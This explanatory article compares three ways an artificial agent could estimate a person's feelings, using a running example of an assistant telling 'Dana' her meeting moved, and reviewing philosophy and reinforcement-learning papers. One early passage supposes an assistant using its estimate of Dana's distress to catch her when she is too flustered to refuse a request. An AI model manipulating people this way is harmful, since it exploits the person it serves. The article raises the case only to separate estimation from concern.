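# Three ways an artificial agent could compute another's feelings: self-projection, cognitive empathy and relational memory

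## What are the three proposed ways of computing another's feelings?

Computational empathy is the study of artificial systems that recognise people's emotional states and respond to them. According to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026), researchers who build robots and animated conversational characters have worked on it since the early 1990s, for uses ranging from virtual counselling to tutoring, and language models have recently revived interest in it. Much of this work concerns how a machine should express itself through its face, voice or text, but the machine also needs a way to estimate what a person feels.

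An artificial agent could compute another's feelings through self-projection, cognitive empathy or relational memory. Suppose a manager moves a two o'clock meeting to ten in the morning, with an hour's notice, and leaves a software assistant to tell Dana, who is presenting. With self-projection, the assistant runs Dana's situation through its own sensitivities to estimate how it would react to such a change. With cognitive empathy, it uses a model of Dana to predict how she will react. With relational memory, it looks up stored records of past dealings with her, such as what happened the last time someone moved one of her meetings. Self-projection makes sense only if the assistant has some internal way of evaluating events that it can consult.

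Such a calculation also uses appraisals and sensitivities. An appraisal is an evaluation of a situation, and it leads to an emotion. Dana's appraisal covers whether the new time is good or bad for her, who caused the change, and whether she can do anything about it. Different appraisals of the same event can produce different emotions. Dana will probably feel irritated if she thinks the manager was careless, and she may feel anxious if she is thinking about her unfinished slides. A sensitivity is how strongly a feature of a situation, such as sudden change or loss of control, affects a particular person or agent. Two presenters could appraise the moved meeting in the same way, but one might barely react while the other spends the hour worrying.

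Lim and Yalçin make the usual distinction between affective and cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is automatically matching another's emotion, so an affectively empathic colleague would grow tense along with Dana. Cognitive empathy is understanding her emotional state, which a colleague can do while staying calm. Lim and Yalçin's definition of cognitive empathy also covers self-projection, since imagining oneself in Dana's place is one way of taking her perspective. The proposal described below uses the term more narrowly, for an estimate based on a model of the other person's sensitivities, and this narrower sense is the useful one for comparing methods.

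Neither ability amounts to empathic concern, which is giving another's welfare weight in one's own choices. An assistant could estimate Dana's distress precisely and use the estimate to pick the moment when she is too flustered to refuse a request. An agent can also appear empathetic without a good estimate of someone's feelings. Lim and Yalçin describe a conversational character, M-Path, whose facial expressions alone were enough for people to perceive affective empathy in it; adding language did not significantly strengthen the impression. This result shows how people perceived M-Path, but not whether it had worked out what they felt.

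### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about how people understand others' feelings long before anyone wrote formulas for agents. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by using their own mind as a model. Alvin Goldman later gave the theory its most comprehensive defence in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised by Barlassina and Gordon in 2017) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals and feeds these into her own decision-making, which runs "off-line" so that she makes no actual move. She then attributes the resulting decision to her opponent. In Goldman's account, the simulator first produces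 an imitation of the other person's state, then recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and finally judges that the other person is in it. She needs hardly any general knowledge of psychology, because she uses her own mind instead.

Theory-theory, the older rival, holds that people apply a theory of minds, made up of principles that connect what people perceive, want, believe and do. For example, someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will decide on that action if nothing else interferes. Theory-theorists think that people use these principles all the time, though they mostly cannot state them. Some, including Alison Gopnik, compare the child to a scientist who collects evidence about other people and revises her hypotheses, while others hold that much of the theory is inborn. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols illustrated the contrast between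 the two camps with an aeroplane. An engineer can calculate how it will behave in bad weather from aerodynamics, or can build a model and fly it.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is really theorising. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much physics he knows, and he saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble one another in a way that they do not resemble bridges. When two systems are relevantly alike, running the process in one gives the right answer for the other, even if the simulator knows no psychology. This reply is a good one for two humans but much less secure for Dana and a software assistant, because nothing guarantees that the assistant's evaluations resemble hers. The resemblance would have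 to come from the assistant's design or training, and someone would have to check it.

Experiments have not settled whether people understand others by simulating them or by applying a theory. Encyclopedia.com's article *Simulation Theory* describes a result that Nichols, Stich and Alan Leslie used against simulation in 1995. People who own a coffee mug demand more money for it than non-owners think it is worth, but people asked to imagine owning one underestimate the price they would demand. Nichols and his colleagues argued that a false theory of one's own preferences easily explains this mistake, while simulation should have produced the right answer because predictor and owner share the same decision-making system. Defenders of simulation replied that the inputs were wrong, because a person who does not own the mug has trouble imagining owning it and her present situation affects what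 she imagines. If they are right, a simulation can fail even when the model is a perfect copy of the target.

The best evidence for simulation theory comes from brain damage. Goldman and Chandra Sripada surveyed patients who had lost much of their capacity to feel fear, disgust or anger. These patients also had trouble recognising the same emotion in other people's faces, although they still understood the concept of it. Simulation theory explains why the two problems occur together, while theory-theory needs an extra assumption to explain it. But the finding is only about faces, and reading a face is a different task from working out how Dana will take a message when she is in another building.

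Most theorists have since moved towards mixed accounts. *Simulation Theory* describes Goldman's version, in which someone predicting another person's decision may first simulate what she would do herself, then correct the result using information about how the other person differs. Gordon, who favours a much purer form of simulation theory, draws a distinction that is even more relevant to agents, between imagining oneself in the situation of a character called Mr Tees and imagining being Mr Tees in that situation, much as an actor takes on a part. The first is self-projection, while the second requires some knowledge of what Mr Tees is like, and therefore a model of him.

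Retrieval from memory fits neither simulation theory nor theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Little Jimmy, who is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone who knows this, and knows that he has just found one, can conclude that he is happy without simulating anything. The conclusion does not rest on a theory of mind in the theory-theorists' sense either, because a fact about Jimmy and dollars does not explain how beliefs, wants and feelings work in general. A memory of one afternoon when Jimmy found a dollar is even less like a theory. But the rule about Jimmy has exceptions. He might not be happy if he finds the dollar where his friend has just dropped it, and people see this readily. One explanation is that they imagine themselves in his situation and let the result overrule the rule. If so, people use simulation to check conclusions drawn from memory,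 and an agent that only looks things up would lack that check.

### The Emotional Genome

In 2026 Jonathan Overturf, an independent developer, wrote all three methods as formulas in a design he calls the Emotional Genome. He published it on the Scuttle Labs site and credits the architecture to himself and Claude, Anthropic's language model. The design page reports no experiment and does not compare the agent's estimates with what people say they feel. It is useful here because it puts the methods in one notation, which makes it easy to see what information each one requires.

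Overturf objects to how developers train agents to raise one narrow score, because an agent finds the shortest way to raise it, which is seldom what the developers wanted. He proposes giving agents a broader internal evaluation made of eight elements and treating every emotion as a combination of these elements.

| Element | What it represents | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Something has shifted | The meeting jumps forward four hours |
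| Self-relevance | How far it involves her | She is the presenter |
| Valence | Good or bad | Bad, since she has less time to prepare |
| Arousal | How much energy the reaction mobilises | She starts to hurry |
| Certainty | How settled the matter is | The new time is fixed; her readiness is not |
| Agency | Whether she, someone else, the world or nothing identifiable caused it | The manager caused it |
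| Temporality | Whether attention points to past, present or future | Her mind is on the next hour |
| Power | Her capacity to act on it | She may or may not be able to finish the slides |

Six of the elements are single numbers. Agency and temporality are distributions whose shares add up to 1, so the agent could assign 0.8 of the cause to the manager and 0.2 to the world. Most of the eight are appraisals in the sense defined above, and Lim and Yalçin list several earlier computational models of appraisal, including OCC and WASABI. Arousal fits less well, because how worked up Dana gets is part of her reaction and hardly a judgement about the meeting. An arousal value for a situation therefore has to mean something like how much it would stir a person of full sensitivity.

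A companion page from Scuttle Labs assigns values to 176 emotional states. It codes irritation with high certainty, another person as the cause and attention on the present, and anxiety with low certainty, no identifiable cause and attention on the future. Both seem reasonable descriptions of how Dana might take the news. However, the assignments are Overturf's own, and they do not always agree with his argument. On the main page, he presents it as a sort of validation that fear and anxiety differ only in agency, and fear and awe only in valence. In the companion tables, fear and anxiety also differ in change, and fear and awe also differ in self-relevance and temporality. Some other neighbours in the tables do differ in a single element, such as anxiety and worry, which differ only in arousal. An agent could use the eight elements as a vocabulary despite these inconsistencies.

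Every agent in the design has the same elements, but agents differ in their sensitivity profiles, which assign a multiplier to each element. Overturf gives parts of two sample profiles. A "reactive" character has 0.9 for change, 0.9 for arousal and 0.3 for power, while a "steady" one has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. A low multiplier for power means that the character feels less able to act, which is the opposite of what "sensitivity" suggests, so the reactive character is more easily overwhelmed. The multipliers also drift with experience. An agent that has stored many high-arousal episodes in some area of its work becomes more sensitive there.

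Overturf calls these stored episodes memotions. Each holds the eight values of an emotion and the context in which it arose. When something new happens, the agent computes the current eight values and runs a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored set of values closest to the current one. If the match is close enough, the old emotion influences the new response.

With these parts in place the three formulas are short. Overturf's names for them are self-empathy, cognitive empathy and relational empathy; in the terms used so far they are:

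- Self-projection: their context × my genome × my sensitivity
- Cognitive empathy: their context × my genome × their sensitivity
- Relational memory: their context × stored records of them

Overturf never defines the multiplication sign. In self-projection and cognitive empathy, it most naturally means that the genome turns the context into values for the eight elements and the profile then scales each value, since he describes sensitivities as multipliers. In relational memory, it cannot mean multiplication, because he describes searching earlier interactions with the same person for matches to the present situation.

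The formulas for self-projection and cognitive empathy differ in one word, but both contain "my genome". In both, the agent appraises Dana's situation with its own machinery, and cognitive empathy changes only the scaling to hers. An agent that takes the change for bad news when Dana is glad of a free afternoon will therefore be wrong under both formulas. Cognitive empathy in this design is a hybrid of the kind Goldman describes, because it uses the agent's own evaluation as the model and adjusts it with information about the person. It has no equivalent of the general laws of theory-theory.

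Relational memory also has a gap. By definition, a memotion records an emotion that the agent itself had. An agent that stored only its own side of each exchange would retrieve how it had felt about Dana's bad morning rather than how she felt. To estimate Dana's feeling, the agent needs records of how she reacted. Overturf does not explain how the agent obtains these records, but it might infer her reactions from what she wrote, or ask her.

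### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with change, arousal and power, three of the eight elements, because Overturf supplies sample multipliers for them and each is a plain number. Agency and temporality are sets of shares that sum to 1, so multiplying every share by the same number and then restoring the sum to 1 would leave them unchanged. The profiles in the example are Overturf's, and everything else is invented for illustration.

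Let the assistant be steady, with sensitivities of (0.3, 0.4, 0.8), and let Dana be reactive, with (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). The moved meeting has the values (0.8, 0.7, 0.5): a large change, fairly stirring, with moderate room to do something about it. Multiplying the situation by Dana's profile, element by element, gives her true reaction:

(0.8 × 0.9, 0.7 × 0.9, 0.5 × 0.3) = (0.72, 0.63, 0.15)

She registers the change strongly, she is agitated, and she feels that she can do little. For self-projection the assistant multiplies the same situation by its own profile and gets (0.24, 0.28, 0.40). The error is the straight-line distance between estimate and truth, which is the square root of the summed squared differences:

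√(0.48² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = √0.4154 ≈ 0.64

For cognitive empathy, suppose the assistant has learned an imperfect profile of Dana, (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). For relational memory, suppose it has a record of her actual reaction to a similar event, (0.63, 0.54, 0.15), and reuses it.

| | Change | Arousal | Power | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's true reaction | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 | |
| Self-projection | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
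| Cognitive empathy | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Relational memory | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Self-projection does badly here. The assistant would be barely bothered by the news and feel it had the matter in hand, so it concludes that Dana feels the same. It might well send her a breezy two-line note. The size of the error depends entirely on the gap between the two profiles, weighted by the situation. If the assistant had been reactive too, self-projection would have given exactly the right answer, even if the assistant knew nothing about Dana. This is a numerical version of the similarity condition from the debate with Dennett.

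An assistant that has never dealt with Dana could use its own profile as a first guess at hers, and cognitive empathy would then give the same result as self-projection. As the learned profile improves, the estimate moves away from the assistant's own reaction and towards Dana's. A profile halfway between the assistant's and Dana's, (0.6, 0.65, 0.55), would halve the error to 0.32. Learning such a profile, and working out what a list of multipliers leaves out about a person, are harder than doing the multiplication.

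Relational memory is almost as accurate without using a profile. Its error comes from the earlier event being slightly milder than the current one, since the stored reaction is what Dana's profile would produce for a disruption with values (0.7, 0.6, 0.5). The assistant only needs to know that the two events are similar, not why Dana reacted as she did. Relational memory would compare much less favorably in a situation unlike any on record.

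The difference between 0.12 and 0.13 is too small to show which method is better. If the earlier event had been slightly closer to the present one, at (0.75, 0.65, 0.5), the stored reaction would have been off by only 0.06 and relational memory would have done better. A more serious problem is that the example defines Dana's true reaction by the same multiplication that cognitive empathy uses, so that method is bound to do well once its profile is nearly right. Real people have no such vector, so researchers have to judge an estimate by comparing it with what the person reports, a measure known as empathic accuracy. No one has published that comparison for the Emotional Genome.

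Overturf nonetheless claims that his design generalises, meaning that it gives correct estimates for situations the agent has never met, because it is "computing from structure, not retrieving from a pattern library". That description fits self-projection and cognitive empathy reasonably well, since an agent can multiply a profile by any situation it can express in the eight elements. Cognitive empathy still relies indirectly on a library, because the agent learns the other person's profile from accumulated records of them. The description does not fit relational memory, which works entirely by retrieving past patterns and which Overturf himself describes as remembering, not simulating.

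## How does an agent use itself as a model of someone else?

In self-projection, the agent describes the other's situation as if it were its own, runs its own evaluation on that description, and attributes the output to the other. Each of these three steps can fail separately. The assistant might leave out of its description that Dana is the one presenting. It might evaluate the change badly even by its own standards. Or it might correctly work out its own reaction but wrongly assume that Dana reacts the same way.

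Researchers have built most of these agents with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and usually a value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect from a situation onwards. It can use either as a model of someone else. Researchers test these agents in gridworlds, small boards on which simulated agents move one square at a time.

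### From goals to values

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), an agent uses its own policy to infer another player's goal. Each player has a hidden goal, and the rewards depend on the goals of both. The policy is a neural network that takes in the board, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next move. The agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped, and compares the predicted move with the one the player actually made. It then adjusts the guessed goal, usually ten times per turn, to make the actual move more likely. The network stays the same during this search. In effect, the agent runs self-projection backwards, by looking for the goal that would have made it move as the other player did.

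In one of the games, two agents cooperate to collect coins of three colours on an 8 × 8 board. Each has a colour that the other cannot see, and both lose reward for coins of the colour that belongs to neither. An agent that knows its partner's colour can therefore collect for both of them. The self-modelling agents picked up clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the penalised colour, while three rival designs picked up about equal numbers of the two. Two of those rivals still predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, so an agent can evidently predict moves fairly well without working out the goal behind them.

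In a competitive game where two agents race for scarce ingredients, the self-modelling agent won about 75–80% of its matches against the rival designs. Its lead was smaller in a game where one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through. An agent can't use its own policy to recognise what its partner is doing until it has learned to play both roles. Across the three games, the self-modelling agent correctly inferred the other player's goal and kept that inference to the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

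The conditions favoured the method because all the players had the same moves and the same kinds of goals, and in the competitive game the self-modelling agent started as a trained copy of one of its rivals. Raileanu and colleagues left it to later work to study players that differ from the self.

A goal such as "collect the orange coins" is still a long way from a feeling. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, came closer by estimating how well things are going for the other agent. They started from Deep Q-Networks, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate Q-values, where a Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Their agent finds the other agent on the board, constructs an imaginary board on which the two have changed places, and takes the highest Q-value that it would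 expect for itself there. This is its estimate of the other's prospects. It then learns to choose actions by a weighted average of the two numbers. Leaving out the discount that the method applies to later rewards, this is:

combined value = β × own value + (1 − β) × own value after changing places

Bussmann and colleagues call β selfishness. When β is 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is near 0, it acts almost entirely on its estimate of the other's reward. As an invented example, suppose that β is 0.5 and a robot shares a room with a cat. Moving up is worth 10 to the robot, but the resulting position would be worth only 2 if the robot were in the cat's place. Moving left is worth 9 from either place. The combined value is 6 for moving up and 9 for moving left, so the robot moves left, while a fully selfish robot would move up.

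The experiments include such a cat. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays in operation. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the board. The robot gets no penalty for harming the cat, but it learns how much reward it loses when it is the victim of a collision, and putting itself in the cat's place lets it apply that lesson to the cat. Over five runs, robots with lower selfishness harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, because getting rid of the cat removes the only danger on the board. Eventually they learned to survive without harming it.

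In a second experiment, a robot and a simulated human collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1.0, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. The robot divided the batteries most evenly when it weighted itself and the human equally. With a selfishness of 0.25, it ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

These results show that projection can change what an agent does, but they provide very little evidence about whether its estimates are right. The cat and the human moved at random, so their behaviour expressed no preferences to compare with the robot's estimate. The experimenters also gave the human the same diminishing returns as the robot. The robot had unusual help with the first step of projection, since the programmers wrote the place-changing procedure by hand and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

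The main weakness, as Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge, is that only some rewards carry over from one agent to another. A fall damages most things with a body, but a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into the wall, and a cat gains nothing by doing so. Two people can disagree about whether a dish is delicious or disgusting. The agent cannot tell which of its own rewards to project onto whom, and their experiments did not cover how it could learn this.

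### Translating the situation

In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) object that Bussmann's method assumes that the other agent has the same values as the learner. They propose a learned translation as a remedy. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice watches another person happily eating liquorice. If she imagines eating the liquorice herself, she will misjudge how the other person feels. She does better if she imagines that the liquorice is chocolate.

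EMOTE does the replacing with a neural network called the Imagination Network. The network takes the board as the other agent sees it and produces an altered board, which then goes into a copy of the learner's own value function. Training teaches the network to produce a board on which the learner would choose the action the other agent actually took, and which differs as little as possible from the real one. A setting δ balances these two aims. As δ approaches 1, the network stops altering the board and the method becomes plain self-projection.

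EMOTE combines self-projection and cognitive empathy. It keeps the agent's own values and changes the situation until those values reproduce the other's behaviour, whereas Overturf's formula for cognitive empathy replaces the agent's sensitivities with the other's. Both methods require information about the particular other. EMOTE learns this from a record of what the other did in each state, and it must train a separate Imagination Network for every agent it models.

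Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in four games. In two, the learner can open a door for the other agent at a small loss to itself, and in the other two it can harm the other agent for a reward. They added EMOTE to one of their earlier systems, which already gave some weight to the other agent's inferred rewards. With EMOTE, the learner opened the door about as often as before or more often, and did less harm.

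The altered boards show what the network learned. It usually turned the other agent's pellets into the learner's pellets, and it turned the learner's pellets into bare floor. This fits an agent that wants its own pellets and ignores the learner's. In the harming games, a button determines which agent can currently hurt the other, and the network learned to reverse it. When the button was 0, its average value on the altered board was between 0.76 and 0.88, and when it was 1, the average was between 0.12 and 0.24. The reversal matches the agents' behavior, since each runs away when the other is dangerous.

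In one of the door games, the Imagination Network sometimes mistakenly turned the button into a pellet that the learner would want. The other agent could not press the button and had no use for it, but the button was in front of the door, and the agent often headed that way. Its behaviour alone did not show whether it was after the button or the door.

A more basic problem is that the test of the inferred rewards looks for a similarity that is partly built in. Senadeera and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with the learner's own rewards for similar things. An agent that earns 10 for its own pellet should infer a similar value when the other agent eats one. This makes the numbers easy to combine, but they are similar partly because the estimates come from the learner's own value function. Many different sets of rewards would produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks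 across the room for liquorice may love it or only mildly prefer it to nothing. Using the learner's scale picks one set of rewards without showing that it is the right one.

Judging how strongly someone reacts is a large part of estimating their feelings, but these systems infer only goals or values. A value is a single number, so a person who fears for her job and a person who has already lost hers could both get the same low value. Of the eight elements described earlier, a value roughly supplies the valence but not certainty, cause or whether attention is on the past or the future. An agent that ran a full appraisal in place of its value function could estimate more of these elements. Calling the output the other's feeling would still be a further claim, and the players in these games could not have confirmed it because they had no feelings to report.

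### A trained agent as a starting point

Raileanu's, Bussmann's and Senadeera's agents all know from the outset which object on the board is another agent. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) wanted a system that works this out for itself. They set it two tasks: agency detection, which means telling purposeful behaviour from other movement, and policy reconstruction, which means inferring an agent's policy from its behaviour. The system receives a sequence of observations of the board, without action labels or a record of the other agent's rewards. They reason that an agent already has one example of purposeful behaviour, its own. If it can predict part of its surroundings by supposing that something like itself is acting there, that part probably contains an agent. The system uses itself only as a starting point for modelling others, whereas self-other overlap training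 pushes a model's internal representations of itself and of others closer together.

The starting point is an agent that has already learned a game. It has an encoder, which turns the picture of the board into an internal description of the state of the world, a transition model, which predicts the next state for each possible action, and a Q-network, which estimates how good states are. The empathy system begins with a copy of all three and watches another agent, the expert, play a different game. At each moment it goes through the following steps:

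1. It encodes the current board as the expert might perceive it.
2. It predicts the state that would follow from each action the expert could take.
3. It estimates how much the expert would value each of these states, and converts the values into probabilities, so that actions with better results are more likely.
4. It averages the predicted states, weighted by these probabilities, to get a forecast of what will happen next.

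Training then adjusts the copied networks to reduce a loss with five terms. The main term measures how far the forecast is from the state the system then observes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. A bad forecast means that something is wrong in the system's model of the expert. Another term penalises entropy, which is high when the action probabilities are spread evenly. Without this penalty, the system could predict a mixture of every possible move and never identify what the expert is trying to do.

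The remaining three terms penalise the encoder, the transition model and the Q-network for moving away from the weights of the original agent. Together they act as a prior, an initial assumption that the other agent is like the original one, which evidence can overturn. Small departures from the original weights incur little penalty, but a large one is worthwhile only if it greatly improves the forecasts. Kuhn and colleagues set the coefficient at 10 for entropy, 100 for the encoder, and 1,000 each for the transition model and the Q-network.

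Kuhn and colleagues tested the system on a 15 × 15 grid. The original agent had learned a food game, in which it collects three items for a reward of 1 each and loses 0.01 for every step. The expert had learned an edge game, with the same step penalty and a reward of 1 for reaching the lower-left edge. A decoy moved at random while the expert played. After watching, the system had to play the edge game itself, choosing its moves by the values it had reconstructed. Across five runs, after 35 episodes it scored far better than a random walk and approached the expert's score. It had received no reward for reaching the edge, and if it had modelled the decoy it would have learned to wander. The researchers conclude that it had implicitly identified which of the two was an agent.

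That conclusion is reasonable for this one board, and the researchers claim only feasibility. There was a single decoy, the system could see everything, and they chose by hand a prior agent whose structure resembled the expert's. They did not test how performance declines when the prior agent and the expert differ more, or how much the results depend on the coefficients. They also did not compare the system with an identical one that started with untrained weights, which would show how much of the system's success came from using itself as a model and how much from watching the expert.

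Even so, Kuhn's system is better designed for meeting strangers than Bussmann's robot, because it uses its own networks as a first guess about the other agent and then revises them, whereas the robot takes its own value as the final answer about the cat. Kuhn's system can make these revisions only if the other agent's differences show in its behavior, which they clearly do when an expert keeps moving to the lower-left edge.

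### Errors that the agent cannot see

Projection can go wrong simply because two people know different things. In an example that Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, take from research on language models, a bag of popcorn carries the label "chocolate", and Sam has seen only the label. An observer who knows what is in the bag and asks what she herself would think gets the wrong answer for Sam. If a friend whom Sam trusts has told her about the popcorn, the right answer changes again, although the bag and the label are the same. Gurney and Marsella therefore propose building candidate models of Sam from the outside, according to what she has encountered, in what order and from whom. Their account is a formal specification, and the program that accompanies it serves only to show that the specification is coherent. (They also use the term "self-projection", but for estimating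 how one's own beliefs look to somebody else.)

An agent that knows exactly what the other knows can still misjudge the other because it weighs the same facts differently. Amornbunchornvej (2026) calls this limit bounded empathy in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*. In his model, agents share words, but each represents their meanings in its own private way. If the other relies on a concept that the agent lacks, the agent misses it entirely. If both have the word but represent it differently, the agent makes a confident prediction that may be wrong.

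In one worked example, two clinicians, A and B, both use the word "pain", but A has mostly treated injuries and B has mostly treated psychosomatic complaints. Each case has an injury component and a psychosomatic component that add up to 1. A multiplies the injury component by 1.3 and the psychosomatic component by 0.7, while B uses 0.7 for injury and 1.3 for psychosomatic. Each orders a scan if the injury product is larger and makes a referral otherwise. A cannot see B's weights, so A predicts B's decision using A's own weights.

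Amornbunchornvej ran 21 cases, from pure injury to purely psychosomatic in steps of 0.05. He reports that A's prediction matched B's decision in 14 of them and failed in 7, which form an unbroken block in the ambiguous middle from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.35, 0.65). The arithmetic is simple enough to check:

| Case (injury, psychosomatic) | A's products | A predicts | B's products | B decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
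| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.91, 0.21 | Scan | 0.49, 0.39 | Scan |
| (0.65, 0.35) | 0.845, 0.245 | Scan | 0.455, 0.455 | Tie |
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.78, 0.28 | Scan | 0.42, 0.52 | Referral |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.65, 0.35 | Scan | 0.35, 0.65 | Referral |
| (0.40, 0.60) | 0.52, 0.42 | Scan | 0.28, 0.78 | Referral |
| (0.35, 0.65) | 0.455, 0.455 | Tie | 0.245, 0.845 | Referral |
| (0.30, 0.70) | 0.39, 0.49 | Referral | 0.21, 0.91 | Referral |

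Both ends of the block are ties. Under the stated rule a tie leads to a referral, so A and B agree at (0.35, 0.65), leaving six disagreements and fifteen agreements. If ties led to a scan instead, A and B would agree at the other end, and there would still be six disagreements. To get seven, A has to choose a scan at its tie while B chooses a referral at its own. Rounding may be the cause, because both ties compare 1.3 × 0.35 with 0.7 × 0.65, and a computer that stored the first product as slightly larger would produce this result. The correction does not affect the argument, since a block of disagreement remains in the middle with agreement on either side.

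A cannot detect the error in the cases outside this block, because it sees only what B does, and there B does what A predicted. Each of these cases looks like further evidence that B thinks as A does, so a clinician who meets mostly clear cases could become very sure of a wrong model. A discovers the mistake only when B makes an unexpected referral for an ambiguous patient. People also lean towards their own viewpoint when they judge others, often without noticing.

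The errors that don't show in behavior can even be larger than those that do. If the products represent how strongly each clinician registers the two components, A's error can be measured by the straight-line distance used for Dana. For a pure injury, A attributes (1.3, 0) to B, whose actual values are (0.7, 0), an error of 0.60. For the evenly mixed case, the error is only about 0.42. So A is furthest from B's actual values in the cases where the two act alike, and closer in the case that reveals the mistake. This can happen because a decision depends only on which product is larger, not on how large they are. An agent that tests its estimates of feelings by whether people then behave as expected would miss the same kind of error.

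Amornbunchornvej stresses that A cannot avoid the error, because its prediction depends only on its own weights and would be the same whatever B's weights were. This is true in the model because he built A with no separate weights for B, no way to learn them and no permission to ask. His simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it involved no clinicians or trained machines. The invisibility applies more generally, to any observer who sees only actions when different inner weightings can lead to the same action, and that would include Kuhn's system too.

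He also gives a machine version, in which a user and a writing assistant share the word "serious". The user uses it for emotional weight and irreversible stakes, while the assistant uses it for formal tone and fewer jokes. The two meanings lead to similar edits in ordinary revisions, but when the user asks for a more serious scene, the assistant makes it stiffer without making it more tragic.

### When the agent is not like a person

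The two clinicians at least have bodies of the same kind. Currie's *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* follows the primatologist Frans de Waal in treating the core of empathy as emotional, as when someone winces automatically at the sight of another person's physical pain. The wince provides a first estimate of that pain before any reasoning, and the estimate is roughly right because bodies respond to injury in similar ways. A software assistant has no such reaction to start from.

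If the assistant's evaluations come from rewards for finishing tasks, a moved meeting only requires it to change one calendar entry and send one message, and it evaluates the situation as good once the message is sent. Projecting that evaluation onto Dana would lead it to conclude that she is content. The assistant would have followed all three steps of self-projection correctly without learning anything about her.

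The assistant's designers could instead give it sensitivities modelled on people's, as Overturf does with his "steady" and "reactive" characters. Projection might then work quite well, but the accuracy would come from what the designers know about people, and the profile the assistant calls its own would describe a typical human. Good results would therefore not be evidence that the assistant has sensitivities of its own.

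Translating the situation, as EMOTE does, helps only when the agent's own world contains something comparable. Senadeera and colleagues state this condition explicitly and define the degree of analogy as the fraction of features in one agent's world that have a counterpart in the other's. Dana's loss of an hour of preparation might have a counterpart for the assistant, which can also run out of time on a task, but her dread of stumbling in front of colleagues might not. In that case, the assistant couldn't get the right answer from its own values however it rewrote Dana's morning, just like the agent that lacks the concept altogether.

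Dana's reply might not reveal the error either. Suppose the assistant projects its own calm onto her and sends its breezy note, and she answers "Thanks, noted." She could write that out of politeness even if she were panicking, but the assistant would count the reply as a success. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that another agent should be able to signal when something very bad has happened to it, so that the learner can find out where its empathy failed. The nearest equivalent for the assistant is to ask Dana how she is taking the news.

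## How can an agent learn what another person is sensitive to?

If the assistant asks Dana how she is taking the news, it can learn what she feels this morning, but not how she will react to the next change. To predict that, it needs to know her lasting sensitivities. In the worked example, cognitive empathy estimated Dana's reaction to within 0.12 because the assistant already had a nearly correct profile of those sensitivities, but the assistant still needs a way to learn such a profile.

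### Forwards and backwards

The forward calculation takes a situation and a person's sensitivities and produces a feeling. The assistant can't observe sensitivities, but it can sometimes observe a reaction, so it has to work backwards from reactions to the sensitivities that probably produced them. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(sensitivity | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | sensitivity) × P(sensitivity)

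The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(sensitivity) is the prior, or how likely each sensitivity was before the agent observed the reaction. P(reaction | sensitivity) comes from the forward model, so an agent without one cannot work backwards from a reaction to a sensitivity.

Suppose one person in four is reactive and the rest are steady. Suppose also that a reactive person answers a schedule change sharply 80% of the time and a steady person 20% of the time. If Dana answers sharply, the weight for "reactive" is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and the weight for "steady" is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Dividing 0.20 by the total of 0.35 gives a 57% chance that Dana is reactive, up from 25%. A second sharp answer to a similar change would raise it to 84%. The assistant can act on these probabilities without deciding which kind of person she is.

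### Emotions in a game of chance

Researchers need measurable events to test a forward calculation, and money is easy to measure. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) had 100 people watch stick figures spin a wheel with three cash prizes and rate, after each spin, how strongly the player felt eight emotions on scales from 1 to 9. The researchers wanted to know what theory ordinary people use to judge a gambler's feelings, and they did not test whether that theory is true of gamblers.

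They tried seven features of each spin as predictors, including how narrowly the player had missed another prize. Three of them did most of the work: the amount won, the prediction error (the amount won minus the average that the wheel would pay), and the size of the prediction error regardless of its direction. For happiness the fitted equation was:

happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × amount won + 0.0350 × prediction error − 0.0177 × |prediction error|

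If a player wins $60 on a wheel that pays $40 on average, the prediction error is +20 and the equation gives a happiness of about 7.2. The same $60 gives 6.8 on a wheel that pays $60 on average, and only 5.8 on one that pays $80, where the error is −20. A shortfall therefore lowers happiness about three times as much as an equal windfall raises it. The coefficients differed for other emotions. Anger, for example, depended on the prediction error but not detectably on the amount won.

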